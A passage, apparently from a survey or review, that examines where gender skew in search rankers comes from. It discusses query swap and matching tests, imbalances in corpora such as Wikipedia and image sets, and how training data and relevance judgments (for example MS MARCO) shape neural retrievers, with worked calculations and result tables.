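| Gov2 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 54% |
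| ClueWeb09 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 36% |
| ClueWeb12 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 45% |

The quality of the results did not change significantly, which counts against the common assumption that less bias means worse retrieval.

The skew was almost the same for the original queries as for those with ordinary expansion, so the gender words that expansion added were not the main source of the skew. On Robust04, ordinary expansion added only 65 gender words across 250 queries, so removing them could have affected at most 65 queries, yet the skew fell for 78% of the queries. Neutral words must have caused much of this drop by steering BM25 towards documents with fewer gender words.

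The experiment therefore shows that changing a query's wording changes the skew in its results. It does not show that the original wording was at fault, because a rewrite that steers away from gendered documents can also compensate for an imbalance in the corpus.

In *Refairmulate*, Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to generate alternatives to neutral MS MARCO queries and trained a second model to choose among them. On the 1,765 non-gendered queries from Rekabsaz and Schedl, the word-count ARaB fell by 60% on average and MRR@10 rose by 89%. They filtered out rewrites whose meaning had drifted, but some of the remaining rewrites still change the question. For example, "how long does it take for marigolds to grow from seed" became "how fast will marigold seeds germinate indoors". When a rewrite changes the question, a fall in gender skew may come from the new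 subject, so it is weak evidence that the old wording caused the skew.

Rewriting queries can also help locate a bias inside a ranker. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) uses this method on encoders, and although it doesn't test gender, the same comparison would be informative there. Rewriting and expanding the queries reduced the encoders' preference for exact word matches by 39% on average, but their preference for short documents was much harder to reduce. This suggests that the second preference lies in the document embeddings, which don't change when the query does.

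### Queries of unequal difficulty

The evidence on whether queries about women are harder to answer than queries about men is mixed. Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues (2025), in *Gender disentangled representation learning in neural rankers*, found that MS MARCO queries about men have higher BM25 scores with their relevant passages, and concluded that these queries are easier to answer. This is weak evidence at best, because longer queries tend to get higher BM25 scores, and finding a passage depends on how its score compares with those of other passages.

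Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, found a gap in the other direction, favoring women. They tested a question-answering system on Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries that NQ-gender draws on. The system correctly answered 82% of 196 questions about women but only 71% of 610 questions about men.

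Neither result shows whether gender itself caused the difference. Researchers can hold difficulty constant by swapping the gender word within a query, or by comparing only equally difficult queries about women and men.

### The swap test

The test has four steps:

1. Take a query with a gender word, such as "career opportunities male nurse", and replace only that word.
2. Discard the pair if either version makes no sense or if the two call for different information.
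3. Run both versions with the same ranker on the same corpus.
4. Compare the scores or the results.

For a bi-encoder, with q_f for the female version of the query and q_m for the male one, the swap changes the score of a document d by

s(q_f, d) − s(q_m, d) = [ f(q_f) − f(q_m) ] · f(d)

Adding a gender to a query should change some scores, since texts about women should score higher for the female query. The system is biased if it treats the male and female queries unequally. In the earlier invented example, "nurse" had the vector (3, 0.5). Suppose "female" adds 1 to the second number and "male" subtracts 1, which gives (3, 1.5) and (3, −0.5). A neutral nursing text at (2, 0) scores 6 for both queries. The women's text at (2, 1) scores 7.5 for the female query, 1.5 more than the neutral text. The men's text at (2, −1) scores 6.5 for the male query, only 0.5 more than the neutral text. A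 user who asks for male nurses is therefore more likely to get neutral texts than a user who asks for female nurses.

The test does not work when swapping the gender changes the correct answer. "Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3?" and the same question about the brother have different answers in different passages, so the relevance judgments for one cannot be used for the other. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) limits its definition of bias to queries whose answers should contain equal amounts of information for both genders, which excludes a request for places to shop for women. Some studies filter their pairs for the same reason. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge how urgently patients need care, leaves out pregnancy and prostate complaints. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a language model to check each swapped sentence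 and gives it "The man is pregnant" as an example to reject.

Swapping gender can also produce a query that hardly anyone would type. Results from Kopeinik and colleagues suggest that "female CEO" is a much more natural query than "male CEO". As with swapped documents, the unusual wording alone could affect the scores. Some words also have no exact counterpart. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a program that swaps gender in novels, turns "chambermaid" into "manservant", which changes the job as well as the gender. It turns "mayoress" into "mayor" but leaves "mayor" unchanged, because a modern reader would find "mayoress" odd.

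Names cause a similar problem, since a different first name can suggest a different age or ethnicity. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore also runs one test that changes the gender words but keeps the name, and another that changes the name but keeps the gender. Neither test is possible for queries about real people, because a question like "what did Clara Barton found?" has no equivalent about a man.

Changing only the gender word in a query can show that a system responds to that word, but not where the difference comes from. *Search Engines Post-ChatGPT* (2024) gives an example from Perplexity, a search engine that writes its answers with a language model. Asked for gift ideas for a seven-year-old, it suggested arts and crafts for a girl, and science and engineering items and outdoor toys for a boy. The stereotype may have come from the language model or from the retrieved web pages. Such systems can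 also give different answers to the same query from one run to the next, so a fair comparison needs many runs of both versions of the query.

### The matching test

Matching compares real queries without changing their wording. Researchers choose features that make a query hard, such as its length, its ambiguity, its topic or how famous the person is. They pair each query about a woman with a query about a man that has similar values for these features, drop unmatched queries, and measure the performance gap again on the pairs. If the gap disappears, the chosen features can account for it.

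Suppose a system correctly answers 80% of entertainment questions and 50% of science questions, whether they are about women or men. If 80 of 100 questions about women concern entertainment and the rest science, but 40 of 100 about men concern entertainment and the rest science, its accuracy is 74% for women and 62% for men. Pairing questions about women and men by topic removes this 12-point gap.

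Gor and colleagues used a regression for the same purpose. Their model was

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the probability of a correct answer, each x is a feature of the question, and each b is the estimated effect of that feature. The features included gender, profession, whether the question began with "who", how many words it shared with the evidence, and whether the person appeared more than twice in the training data. With these included, being about a man or a woman had no statistically significant effect. Questions about scientists had roughly half the odds of a correct answer, although that estimate was itself only borderline significant.

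They warn against reading this as proof that gender makes no difference. Questions about women in Natural Questions are mostly about entertainers, so there is little data on how the system handles questions about women scientists. Pairing questions about men with similar questions about women would not fix this, because few of the science questions about men would have a match, and the result would apply mainly to entertainment.

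Matching can also remove part of the bias under study. In the earlier example of an encyclopedia with shorter articles on female chemists, researchers might match on article length as a measure of fame. They would then compare women with long articles to men with long articles, and the gap caused by thin coverage of women would shrink or vanish. Query length is safer to match on because the corpus does not determine it. The BM25 score of the relevant passage is riskier because it depends on how the corpus describes women and on which passages the annotators marked.

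Matching queries on how well BM25 does can still be useful for studying the ranker alone. If a neural ranker does worse on queries about women than on paired queries where BM25 does equally well, the corpus and the relevance judgments become less likely explanations. They can't be ruled out, because they can affect the two rankers differently. Comparing that gap with the gap found when pairs are matched only on query length gives a rough idea of how much of the bias BM25 shares.

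## Bias that comes from the documents being searched

A ranker can only return what its corpus contains. Even a ranker that doesn't use gender can return mostly documents about men if the corpus has fewer documents about women, if those documents are less detailed, or if they describe women in words that match fewer queries.

### Fewer documents, thinner ones and different words

Wikipedia is a convenient example because volunteers count its biographies. On 20 June 2026, 435,186 of the 2,135,812 biographies in the English edition, or 20.38%, were about women, up from 15.53% in October 2014, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group that writes missing articles about women. *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (2026) gives a slightly lower Wikimedia Foundation estimate of 19%. Women made up 28% of the biographies added in 2025. If that rate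 continues, their overall share will keep rising slowly but never pass 28%.

Women can have fewer biographies than men in a field even when Wikipedia covers them at a higher rate. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a census of biology professors at US research universities, in which women were 25% more likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography in 2024. *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (WIA Report, 2026) gives the figures as 9.36% of 2,104 women and 7.47% of 3,721 men, or about 197 women and 278 men. Men had more biographies because there are more male professors, so a search of these articles for "biology professor" that ignored gender would return more men.

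The women's biographies in that census also tended to be longer than those of men with a similar citation record, so articles about women aren't always shorter. When they are, the difference in length can create a performance gap. It can also skew results, because many systems split documents into passages and rank the passages. If ten articles about men yield 30 passages each and ten articles about women yield 10 each, 75% of the passages are about men.

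Links between documents can have a similar effect. Someone who follows links from a random Wikipedia article is much less likely to reach an article about a female artist than one about a male artist, according to Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia’s Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*. A search engine that favours pages with many incoming links, as Google's PageRank does, could therefore rank articles about women lower without using gender.

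The wording of articles differs too. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015) found that Wikipedia covered notable women about as well as notable men, but that articles about women focused disproportionately on marriage and divorce. Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, looked at where in the article such events appear. They collected data on 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations and used a program to find the words for events, such as "wedding" or "election", in the sections headed "Career" and "Personal Life". For each event e, they computed an odds ratio:

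odds ratio(e) = [ n_m(e) / (N_m − n_m(e)) ] / [ n_f(e) / (N_f − n_f(e)) ]

Here n_m(e) is the number of times event e occurs in the men's sections, and N_m is the total number of events in those sections. The symbols with f are the same counts for women. If "wedding" made up 10 of 1,000 events for men and 40 of 1,000 for women, the ratio would be 0.24. The table shows the five events with the most female ratios and the five with the most male ratios for four of the occupations.

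| Occupation | Women's career sections | Men's career sections |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | divorce, marriage, involve, organize, wedding | argue, election, protest, rise, shoot |
| Actors | divorce, wedding, guest, name, commit | support, arrest, war, sue, trial |
| Dancers | married, marriage, depart, arrive, organize | drop, team, choreograph, explore, break |
| Chefs | hire, meet, debut, eliminate, sign | include, focus, explore, award, raise |

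Loretta Young's article describes her elopement with Grant Withers under "Career", while his article puts it under "Personal Life".

Sun and Peng used a swap test to check whether the program was better at spotting weddings in sentences about women, which would produce the same pattern. They took sentences in which the program had correctly found an event, made copies with 50 female and 50 male names and matching pronouns, and ran the program again. It performed about equally well for both genders on most events. Where its success rates differed by more than five percentage points, they divided the counts by the success rate to correct them. The differences therefore come mostly from the articles, not the program.

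Such wording could affect rankings in a search that uses BM25, though Sun and Peng did not run any searches. Suppose two novelists, a man and a woman, have career sections of average length. His mentions "award" four times, while hers mentions it once and uses the remaining space to describe a divorce. At the typical setting, "award" adds 1.69 times as much to his score for the query "novelist award" as to hers.

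### The blind-ranker argument

Fewer documents are enough to skew the results, even if the texts about women are just as long and just as relevant. Suppose a corpus has 200 equally relevant documents about chief executives, 170 about men and 30 about women. If the ranker is blind to gender, every document has the same chance of reaching the top ten. The average number of women there is

10 · 30 / 200 = 1.5

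About 19% of such lists would contain no women, and fewer than 1% would contain five or more. If the only gender words in each document are those of its subject, the yes/no version of RaB averages (8.5 − 1.5)/10 = 0.70, which equals the imbalance of the 200 documents, (170 − 30)/200.

This ranker has a swap difference of zero, so making its embeddings more neutral could not reduce the skew. This is consistent with Rekabsaz and Schedl's finding that even BM25's results lean male on neutral queries. Real encoders may still be biased, but making them neutral would not be enough to remove the skew.

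### The argument tested on image search

Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) made the same argument for image search in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into comparable embeddings. If the image embeddings are statistically independent of gender, so is any score computed from them for a fixed query. The highest-scoring images should therefore have about the same gender mix as the whole image set.

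Kong and colleagues' main test set contained the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations, with gender labels from crowd workers. For the query "engineer", they sorted all the images by score and divided them into groups of about 30. With unchanged CLIP, higher-scoring groups had a larger share of men. They then removed the embedding dimensions most closely tied to gender. After that, score and gender were almost uncorrelated, but men still outnumbered women across the range of scores.

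To measure the imbalance over all 45 queries, they used

AbsBias@K = average over queries of | men − women | / K

where K is the number of images returned. A value of 0.4 means a split of 70 to 30. After the removal, most occupations clustered around 0.4, which Kong and colleagues give as the imbalance of the whole image set. The table also shows recall, the share of the relevant images that made the top 100.

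| Method | AbsBias@100 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 0.62 | 58.3% |
| Gender-related numbers removed | 0.38 | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.23 | 44.0% |
| Balanced selection, gender known | 0.00 | 49.1% |

The drop from 0.62 to 0.38 may overstate the encoder's share of the bias. The paper reports 0.64 for random selection, but random picks from the whole set should score about 0.4, so the reported figure probably refers to picks from each occupation's own images. If so, the results from unchanged CLIP were no more skewed than the images of each occupation. Removing gender may then have lowered the skew partly by mixing in images of other occupations, which would also explain the lower recall.

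A ranker can be "blind to gender" in two senses. It can ignore gender but still recognise the topic, in which case it reproduces the gender mix of the documents on that topic. Alternatively, its embeddings can be fully independent of gender, as the proof by Kong and colleagues assumes. Such embeddings must also lose some information about the topic, because topic can indicate gender. In a corpus where most nursing texts are about women, for example, knowing that a text is about nursing makes it possible to guess the gender.

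Adversarial training, which trains the encoder against a classifier that predicts gender from the embeddings, produced a value below 0.4. A ranker that ignores gender should not produce a value that low on this image set, so the method probably made the ranking favour the rarer gender.

Kong and colleagues propose balanced selection, which ranks men's and women's images separately and takes the best 50 of each. When genders were predicted rather than known, the imbalance was between 0.06 and 0.14, depending on the predictor. This success does not show whether the skew comes from the encoder or the images, because choosing equal numbers removes it in either case.

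Balanced selection lowers recall partly because the test treats Google's results as the relevant images. If those results show 80 men and 20 women for an occupation, a balanced list of 100 can include at most 50 of the men and all 20 women, or 70 of the 100 relevant images.

The main conclusion also held on an ordinary photo collection, Flickr30k, where gender labels came from the captions. Removing gender-related numbers lowered the average male surplus in the top ten results only from 0.36 to 0.30, while balanced selection lowered it to 0.16.

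### Comparing the results with the corpus

The simplest test of the corpus's role compares the gender share in the results with the share in the corpus, which RaB does not do. In the chief executive example, an average of 1.5 women in the top ten would mean that the ranker adds no skew. A single list can't show this, because a ranker that ignores gender will often return no women or three. Over 100 similar queries, that ranker's average should fall between about 1.3 and 1.7 in 95% of experiments.

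Whether a search looks biased can depend on which documents its results are compared with. Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red cites a 2023 analysis by Andrew Gray, in which women made up 24.5% of the biographies of living people born in the 1990s. Without athletes, the share was 50.5%. If a search for young novelists returned 25% women, it would look unbiased compared with all these biographies, but the appropriate comparison is with the biographies of non-athletes.

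Researchers should ideally compare the results with the documents relevant to the query. Identifying those documents requires relevance judgments, which may themselves be biased. The comparison also does not control for document quality. If the texts about women are less detailed, a ranker that ignores gender may place them lower, and women's share of the results will then fall below their share of the relevant documents.

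### Changing the corpus

A more direct test changes the corpus while keeping the queries and the encoder fixed. In the chief executive example, adding 140 equally relevant texts about women, or removing 140 about men, will make a blind ranker return five women in the top ten on average. If the results still average only three women, the number of documents can't explain the shortfall.

Removing documents from the corpus doesn't change the scores a bi-encoder gives the remaining ones, only which documents they are ranked against. With BM25, the scores can change too, because its word weights depend on the corpus.

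Removing documents can make the results worse. Kong and colleagues decided against balancing the image set before the search because doing so could discard highly relevant images, especially from a very skewed set. In the chief executive example, balancing would discard 82% of the texts about men.

Added texts may differ from the existing ones in length, style or subject as well as gender. A language model could write them to a fixed length, but the encoder might score machine-written text differently from human-written text. New web pages start with few incoming links, so a search engine that uses links may rank them low regardless of gender.

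Gender-swapped copies avoid most of these differences. Researchers replace every text about a man with the same text about a woman, and the reverse. The example then has 170 texts about women and 30 about men. A ranker that ignores gender words returns the same ten texts as before, with the genders reversed. For each query,

women in the top ten before the swap + women in the top ten after it = 10

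Suppose the results include one woman before the swap and nine after it. The ranker then shows no preference for either gender's words, and the original skew came from the number of texts about women or from other features of those texts. If the results include only seven women after the swap, the two counts add up to 8 instead of 10, and the ranker favours male wording.

The swapped copies keep everything else typical of texts about women or men, so the test can't show what would happen if editors wrote about both genders in the same way. For example, a swapped version of Loretta Young's career section would describe a male actor's elopement. As in other swap tests, false statements and unusual wording can also affect the scores.

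### Coverage and ranking in academic search

A person can be hard to find because few pages about them exist or because the search engine ranks those pages low. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) examined Google results for 1,182 women and 200 men who were German professors in computer science and in social work or social pedagogy. The researchers searched for each professor's name and institution and sorted the first 100 results into types, such as university pages, research profiles and news.

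Urchs and colleagues found that men had more links in most categories and that women more often had very few. Women's links did not generally rank lower, and in several categories they ranked slightly higher, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. The researchers found no overt discrimination by the search engine and warned against attributing the differences to algorithms alone.

These results suggest that the two groups differ more in coverage than in ranking. They can't establish this, because a page that Google ranks below the top 100 is missing from the data, just as it would be if nobody had written it.

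The groups differ in more than gender. About 73% of the women taught social work at universities of applied sciences, which focus on practice and teaching, compared with 25% of the men. Half of the men worked at traditional universities, but 8% of the women did. Either difference could give the men more links. Incomplete university profiles are a less likely explanation, since 70% of the women and 66% of the men listed their publications there.

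To separate coverage from ranking, researchers need a list of existing documents that doesn't come from the search engine. In a second experiment, Urchs and colleagues had such lists for 80 of the professors, 40 women and 40 men, who had posted their publications on their university profiles. They entered the professors' keywords into three publication databases and collected up to 1,000 results for each keyword. Of the 48,541 publications they found, only 44 matched the name of one of these professors.

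With so few matches, a comparison between women and men means little. A missing publication may have appeared with another publisher, not match the keyword, or rank below the first 1,000 results. Researchers could search for each listed publication by its exact title to check whether the database contains it, then compare keyword rankings for only the publications it contains.

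## Bias that comes from training data and relevance judgments

A ranker can learn to favour one gender from both its pre-training text and the relevance judgments used afterwards. The direct test is to change the data, retrain the ranker, and measure its bias on the same queries and corpus.

### Pre-training text

Rekabsaz and Schedl compared BM25 with six neural rankers on their 1,765 non-gendered queries from MS MARCO. Two of the rankers were versions of BERT, a pre-trained language model. The other four (KNRM, ConvKNRM, MatchPyramid and PACRR) were networks that start from one vector per word. All six reranked passages that BM25 had found.

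The researchers measured result skew in 16 ways, using the yes/no and word-count variants of RaB and ARaB for the top 5, 10, 20 and 30 results. Every ranker's results skewed male, and the neural rankers' results skewed more than BM25's in all but 4 of the 96 comparisons. On the yes/no version of RaB for the top 10, BM25 scored 0.039 and the smaller BERT ranker scored 0.056. This means that, on average, the top 10 results had 0.39 more passages with male words than with female words under BM25, and 0.56 more under the BERT ranker.

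The 96 comparisons are weaker evidence than 96 independent comparisons would be, because they measure the same six rankers on the same queries in overlapping ways. They also don't isolate the effect of pre-training, since the neural rankers differ from BM25 in their design and in having learned from relevance judgments.

To test the effect of pre-training separately, Rekabsaz and Schedl trained each of the four word-vector rankers twice on MS MARCO, once starting from GloVe vectors (a set of pre-trained word embeddings) and once from random vectors. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the GloVe version had at least as much male skew as the random version. The table shows one typical result and one exception, both for the top 10.

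| Ranker and measure | BM25 | Random start | GloVe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchPyramid, yes/no RaB | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| ConvKNRM, word-count ARaB | 0.076 | 0.075 | 0.066 |

Initializing the rankers with random vectors instead of GloVe embeddings removes everything GloVe had learned, not only its gender associations. GloVe also improved the rankers, for example raising ConvKNRM's mean reciprocal rank from 0.243 to 0.268. If the relevant passages are more often about men, a better ranker could show more male skew for that reason alone. The ablation therefore suggests that pre-training adds to the skew, but not that gender associations are the cause.

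A cleaner test would pre-train two networks on the same text, except that the gender words would be swapped in half of the sentences given to one network. In that network's text, "nurse" would then occur about as often with "he" as with "she", while most other information stayed the same. This test would also work for BERT, which the GloVe ablation left out even though the BERT rankers had the highest skew overall.

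### What the relevant passages contain

A ranker can learn from relevance judgments that certain kinds of document are usually relevant, whatever the query. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, demonstrated this with an artificial signal. They put the string "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the unjudged ones, then trained two small encoders on this data. In the test data, only half of the relevant documents had the string. The trained encoders ranked relevant documents without the string lower than those with it, while BM25, which doesn't learn from judgments, did not.

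Male words could have the same effect as "[X]" if annotators marked passages containing them as relevant more often than comparable passages without them. Valentini and colleagues didn't study gender, and they caution that their evidence from real datasets is only correlational.

In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues examined the passages that annotators had marked as relevant in MS MARCO. They used their BERT classifier to label queries as about women, about men or neutral, and took 1,405 of each. They analysed the relevant passages for these queries with LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories such as anger and achievement.

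Passages for queries about women had more words for anxiety and sadness, and scored higher on reward, risk avoidance and words about thinking. Passages for queries about men had more words for anger, and scored higher on power, achievement and personal concerns such as work and money. Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that stereotypes are common in the relevance judgments.

The word counts differ between the passages, but the annotators may not have caused the difference. The human-labelled queries include "what is mammogram screening?" and "how many rings does michael jordan has?" A good answer about mammograms will probably mention risk, and one about Jordan will mention achievement. To find the annotators' contribution, researchers would have to compare the passage annotators marked with the unmarked ones they saw for the same query.

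### Whether gender affects annotators' ratings

In *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) tested whether the gender in a text affects how annotators rate its relevance. They took six queries from Grep-BiasIR. Each query had a relevant and a non-relevant text, and each text had a male and a female version. For each version, 50 crowd workers in the US rated relevance from 0 to 3. The table gives the average ratings.

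| Query | Expected stereotype | Relevant text, female / male | Non-relevant text, female / male |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is considered plus size | Female | 0.96 / 1.02 | 0.70 / 1.00 |
| how to become ceo | Male | 1.62 / 1.74 | 0.44 / 0.70 |
| when do babies start eating whole food | Female | 1.74 / 1.64 | 0.62 / 0.72 |
| what is the IQ of a gifted person | Male | 1.70 / 1.88 | 0.40 / 0.52 |
| how to easily clean at home | Female | 2.10 / 1.76 | 0.64 / 0.84 |
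| how to build muscles | Male | 1.38 / 1.48 | 0.98 / 1.30 |

Ratings of the relevant texts followed the stereotype for five of the six queries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If the direction were random, at least five of the six would follow it about 11% of the time. The largest difference was for the cleaning query (p = 0.053). Its female version mentions a "housewife", and the unusual word "houseman" in its male version may have lowered that version's rating.

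For the non-relevant texts, only three of the six differences followed the stereotype. The one significant result, for the plus-size query, went against it (p = 0.048). With 12 tests, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold is about 46%. The male version received the higher rating for all six non-relevant texts, which could mean that raters slightly prefer male wording in general, but the researchers had not set out to test that.

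The ratings in Krieg and colleagues' paper don't support the claim that female stereotypes influence relevance judgments, although its introduction describes the stereotypes as significantly influential and *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025) repeats the claim. Krieg and colleagues write that they can't draw reliable conclusions from so few queries and participants.

The experiment doesn't show that annotators are unbiased either. With 50 ratings per version and this much disagreement between raters, it would have missed a true difference of 0.3 points about half the time. The raters also judged one text at a time, whereas the MS MARCO editors chose from around ten passages. A slight preference might not change a rating but could decide which of two equally good passages an editor uses.

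Language models that replace human annotators may have biases of their own. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found that the models' disagreements with human judgments are concentrated in certain kinds of queries, such as requests for definitions. The paper did not test for gender bias, but researchers could use the same method to check whether the disagreements are more common for queries about women.

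### A performance gap in MS MARCO

Relevance judgments also affect the performance gap because rankers learn from them and researchers use them to score the results. Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers*, measured this gap on 1,405 MS MARCO queries about women and 1,405 about men. The same kind of BERT classifier chose the queries, so both groups probably include some neutral ones. The researchers tested BM25 and versions of the neural retriever Sentence-BERT built on different pre-trained networks.

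| Ranker | MRR@10, queries about men | MRR@10, queries about women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.278 | 0.228 | 0.050 |
| Sentence-BERT with BERT-tiny | 0.407 | 0.340 | 0.067 |
| Sentence-BERT with MiniLM | 0.491 | 0.429 | 0.062 |

All three did better on queries about men. The paper reports each gap as a percentage of the score on queries about women, and by that measure BM25 has the largest gap (22%) and MiniLM the smallest (14%). In absolute terms, BM25 has the smallest gap. Whether the neural networks widen or narrow the gap therefore depends on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms.

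### What the BM25 gap rules out

BM25 has no encoder or pre-training and does not learn from relevance judgments, so none of these can have caused its 5-point gap. A gap of roughly the size seen in the neural rankers can therefore arise without gender bias in a neural network.

Although the two gaps are similar in size, 5 of MiniLM's 6.2 points may not have the same cause as BM25's gap. MiniLM can match a query with a passage that uses different words, so it may avoid some of BM25's failures, but its training may introduce others.

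The performance gap could still arise because queries about women are harder, because passages about women are less detailed or match the queries less well, or because the relevance judgments leave out more of the relevant passages for those queries.

MRR@10 can't distinguish between these explanations because it depends only on the rank of the first marked passage. Suppose a ranker puts a good passage first for every query. For 80 of 100 queries about men, the annotators marked that passage, and for the other 20 they marked an equally good one in second place. MRR@10 is then

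0.80 · 1 + 0.20 · 0.5 = 0.90

If the annotators marked the top passage as relevant for only 60 of 100 queries about women, and the second passage for the other 40, MRR@10 for women is 0.80. The measured gap is 10 points, even though every user gets a good answer at the top.

Each explanation needs its own test. New annotators could judge all of the top ten results for both groups, which would show how much of the gap comes from missing judgments. Matching queries on length and topic would help to test whether the queries about women are harder. Researchers could also rewrite the passages about women to be as detailed as those about men, then run the same queries again to test whether the difference in detail contributes to the gap.

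### Retraining on balanced pairs

Seyedsalehi and colleagues proposed a more specific cause, that queries about men share more words with their relevant passages. They measured this overlap with the BM25 score between each query and its relevant passage, and the scores were higher for queries about men. For BM25 itself, this explanation almost restates the gap, since a passage with a low score tends to rank low. For a neural ranker, the hypothesis is that pairs with many shared words are easier to learn from, so the ranker learns to answer queries about men better.

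To test the hypothesis, they balanced a training set that had about 14,000 queries about each gender, in two ways:

- **Query matching:** They sorted the queries into bins by BM25 score, paired each query about a man with one about a woman from the same bin, and dropped queries without a partner.
- **Query generation:** They had a language model write new queries for MS MARCO passages, and added some of these until each bin held equal numbers for women and men.

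They then retrained the rankers on each balanced set. Both methods reduced the gap significantly, and query generation reduced it more. The ranker built on the DistilRoBERTa network did equally well on queries about women and men, and its average quality over all queries did not fall.

Since the test queries and the corpus stayed the same, the change in training data must have caused the reduction. But balance may not be the reason, because query matching also makes the training set smaller and query generation also adds machine-written queries. The researchers compared the balanced sets only with the original set. Training on a random sample the size of the matched set, or adding as many generated queries without balancing them, would show whether balance matters.

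Even if retraining reduced the gap to zero, that wouldn't show that the imbalance had caused all of it. BM25 does 5 points worse on the test queries about women, and retraining the neural ranker doesn't change that. If those queries are harder, a ranker that handles both genders equally well should still score lower on them. The retrained DistilRoBERTa ranker may have closed the gap by becoming better at queries about women than at equally hard queries about men.

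### Changing result skew through the training data

Two other experiments changed the training data to reduce skew in the results. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues changed the negatives, the examples of wrong answers. For each query, they made 12 of the 20 negatives the most gendered passages in BM25's top 1,000, instead of picking all 20 at random from that list.

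Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, in *De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, added synthetic relevance judgments. A language model wrote a query for each passage in MS MARCO, and a classifier labelled the queries by gender. The researchers then paired queries about women with queries about men when the queries' passages had similar LIWC word counts, and added these pairs to the training set at a ratio of 25%.

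The table shows the word-count ARaB for the top 10 results of BERT rerankers. The smaller query set contains the 215 queries for which skewed results could reinforce inequality.

| Change to the training data | Queries | Skew before | Skew after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More gendered negatives | 1,765 | 0.128 | 0.097 | 25% |
| More gendered negatives | 215 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 9% |
| Added balanced pairs | 1,765 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 18% |
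| Added balanced pairs | 215 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 34% |

Both changes reduced retrieval quality only slightly on the standard MS MARCO test queries. MRR@10 fell from 0.369 to 0.358 with the gendered negatives and from 0.308 to 0.300 with the balanced pairs, and neither drop was statistically significant. Raising the ratio of balanced pairs to 35% lowered MRR@10 by a significant 5.7%.

The experiment with negatives shows how to reduce skew but does not identify its source. It trains the ranker to treat strongly gendered passages, male or female, as wrong answers, which could reduce the skew even if the original negatives had been perfectly balanced and all the skew had come from the corpus. The experiment with added pairs has a similar weakness, because it was not compared with adding the same number of unbalanced generated pairs.

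Training data can even reverse a bias. Kim and colleagues trained an encoder, GTE-base, on only 172 questions, with relevant documents about women and negatives about men. On a scale from −1 (the top document is always about a man) to 1 (always about a woman), the original encoder scored −0.52 on their validation data, and some of the retrained versions reached 1.00. The original preference for men could still have come from pre-training, the relevance judgments or the corpus, rather than from training pairs like these.

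### Tracing a bias through the stages of training

Researchers can find out when a bias arises by keeping a copy of the ranker from each stage of training and testing all the copies on the same queries and documents. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, did this for another bias, a preference for text written by language models over human text with the same meaning. The method would also work for gender bias, though their results are not evidence about it.

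The study used two datasets, SciFact and NQ320K, with each passage in a human version and a version rewritten by a language model. It put both versions in one corpus and computed NDCG twice, counting only the human passages as relevant and then only the rewritten ones. The figures below are for the top result and give the human score minus the rewritten score, as a percentage of the average of the two, so positive values mean a preference for human text. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum of the scores, which would halve the figures.) The last three versions of the encoder Contriever each started from the first.

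| Version of Contriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training on relevance judgments | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| After training on MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| After training on the dataset's human passages | −16.5 | 96.4 |
| After training on the rewritten passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Contriever ranked human-written text higher than machine-generated text until it was trained on MS MARCO. Someone who tested the encoder only after that training could have wrongly attributed its bias to its design or pre-training.

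The other encoders fit this account less well. Xion and Nejdl tested four encoders on both datasets. After training on MS MARCO, the encoder preferred machine-written text in seven of the eight cases, but training had shifted it that way in only five. In the other three, training had weakened or slightly reversed an existing preference for machine-written text. The paper's claim that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine-written text is therefore too strong.

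Knowing the stage at which the bias arises does not show what in the data caused it. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied the same bias in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* and suspected that the style of the judged passages was the cause. Passages marked relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and so is machine-written text.

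Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers that differed only in their negatives, the passages used as irrelevant examples. When the negatives were passages that annotators had marked relevant to other queries, they had much the same style as the relevant examples. The preference for machine-written text was weak in this case, at −0.023 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.109 when the negatives came from the rest of the corpus. Huang and colleagues caution that changing the negatives also changes how hard the training examples are.

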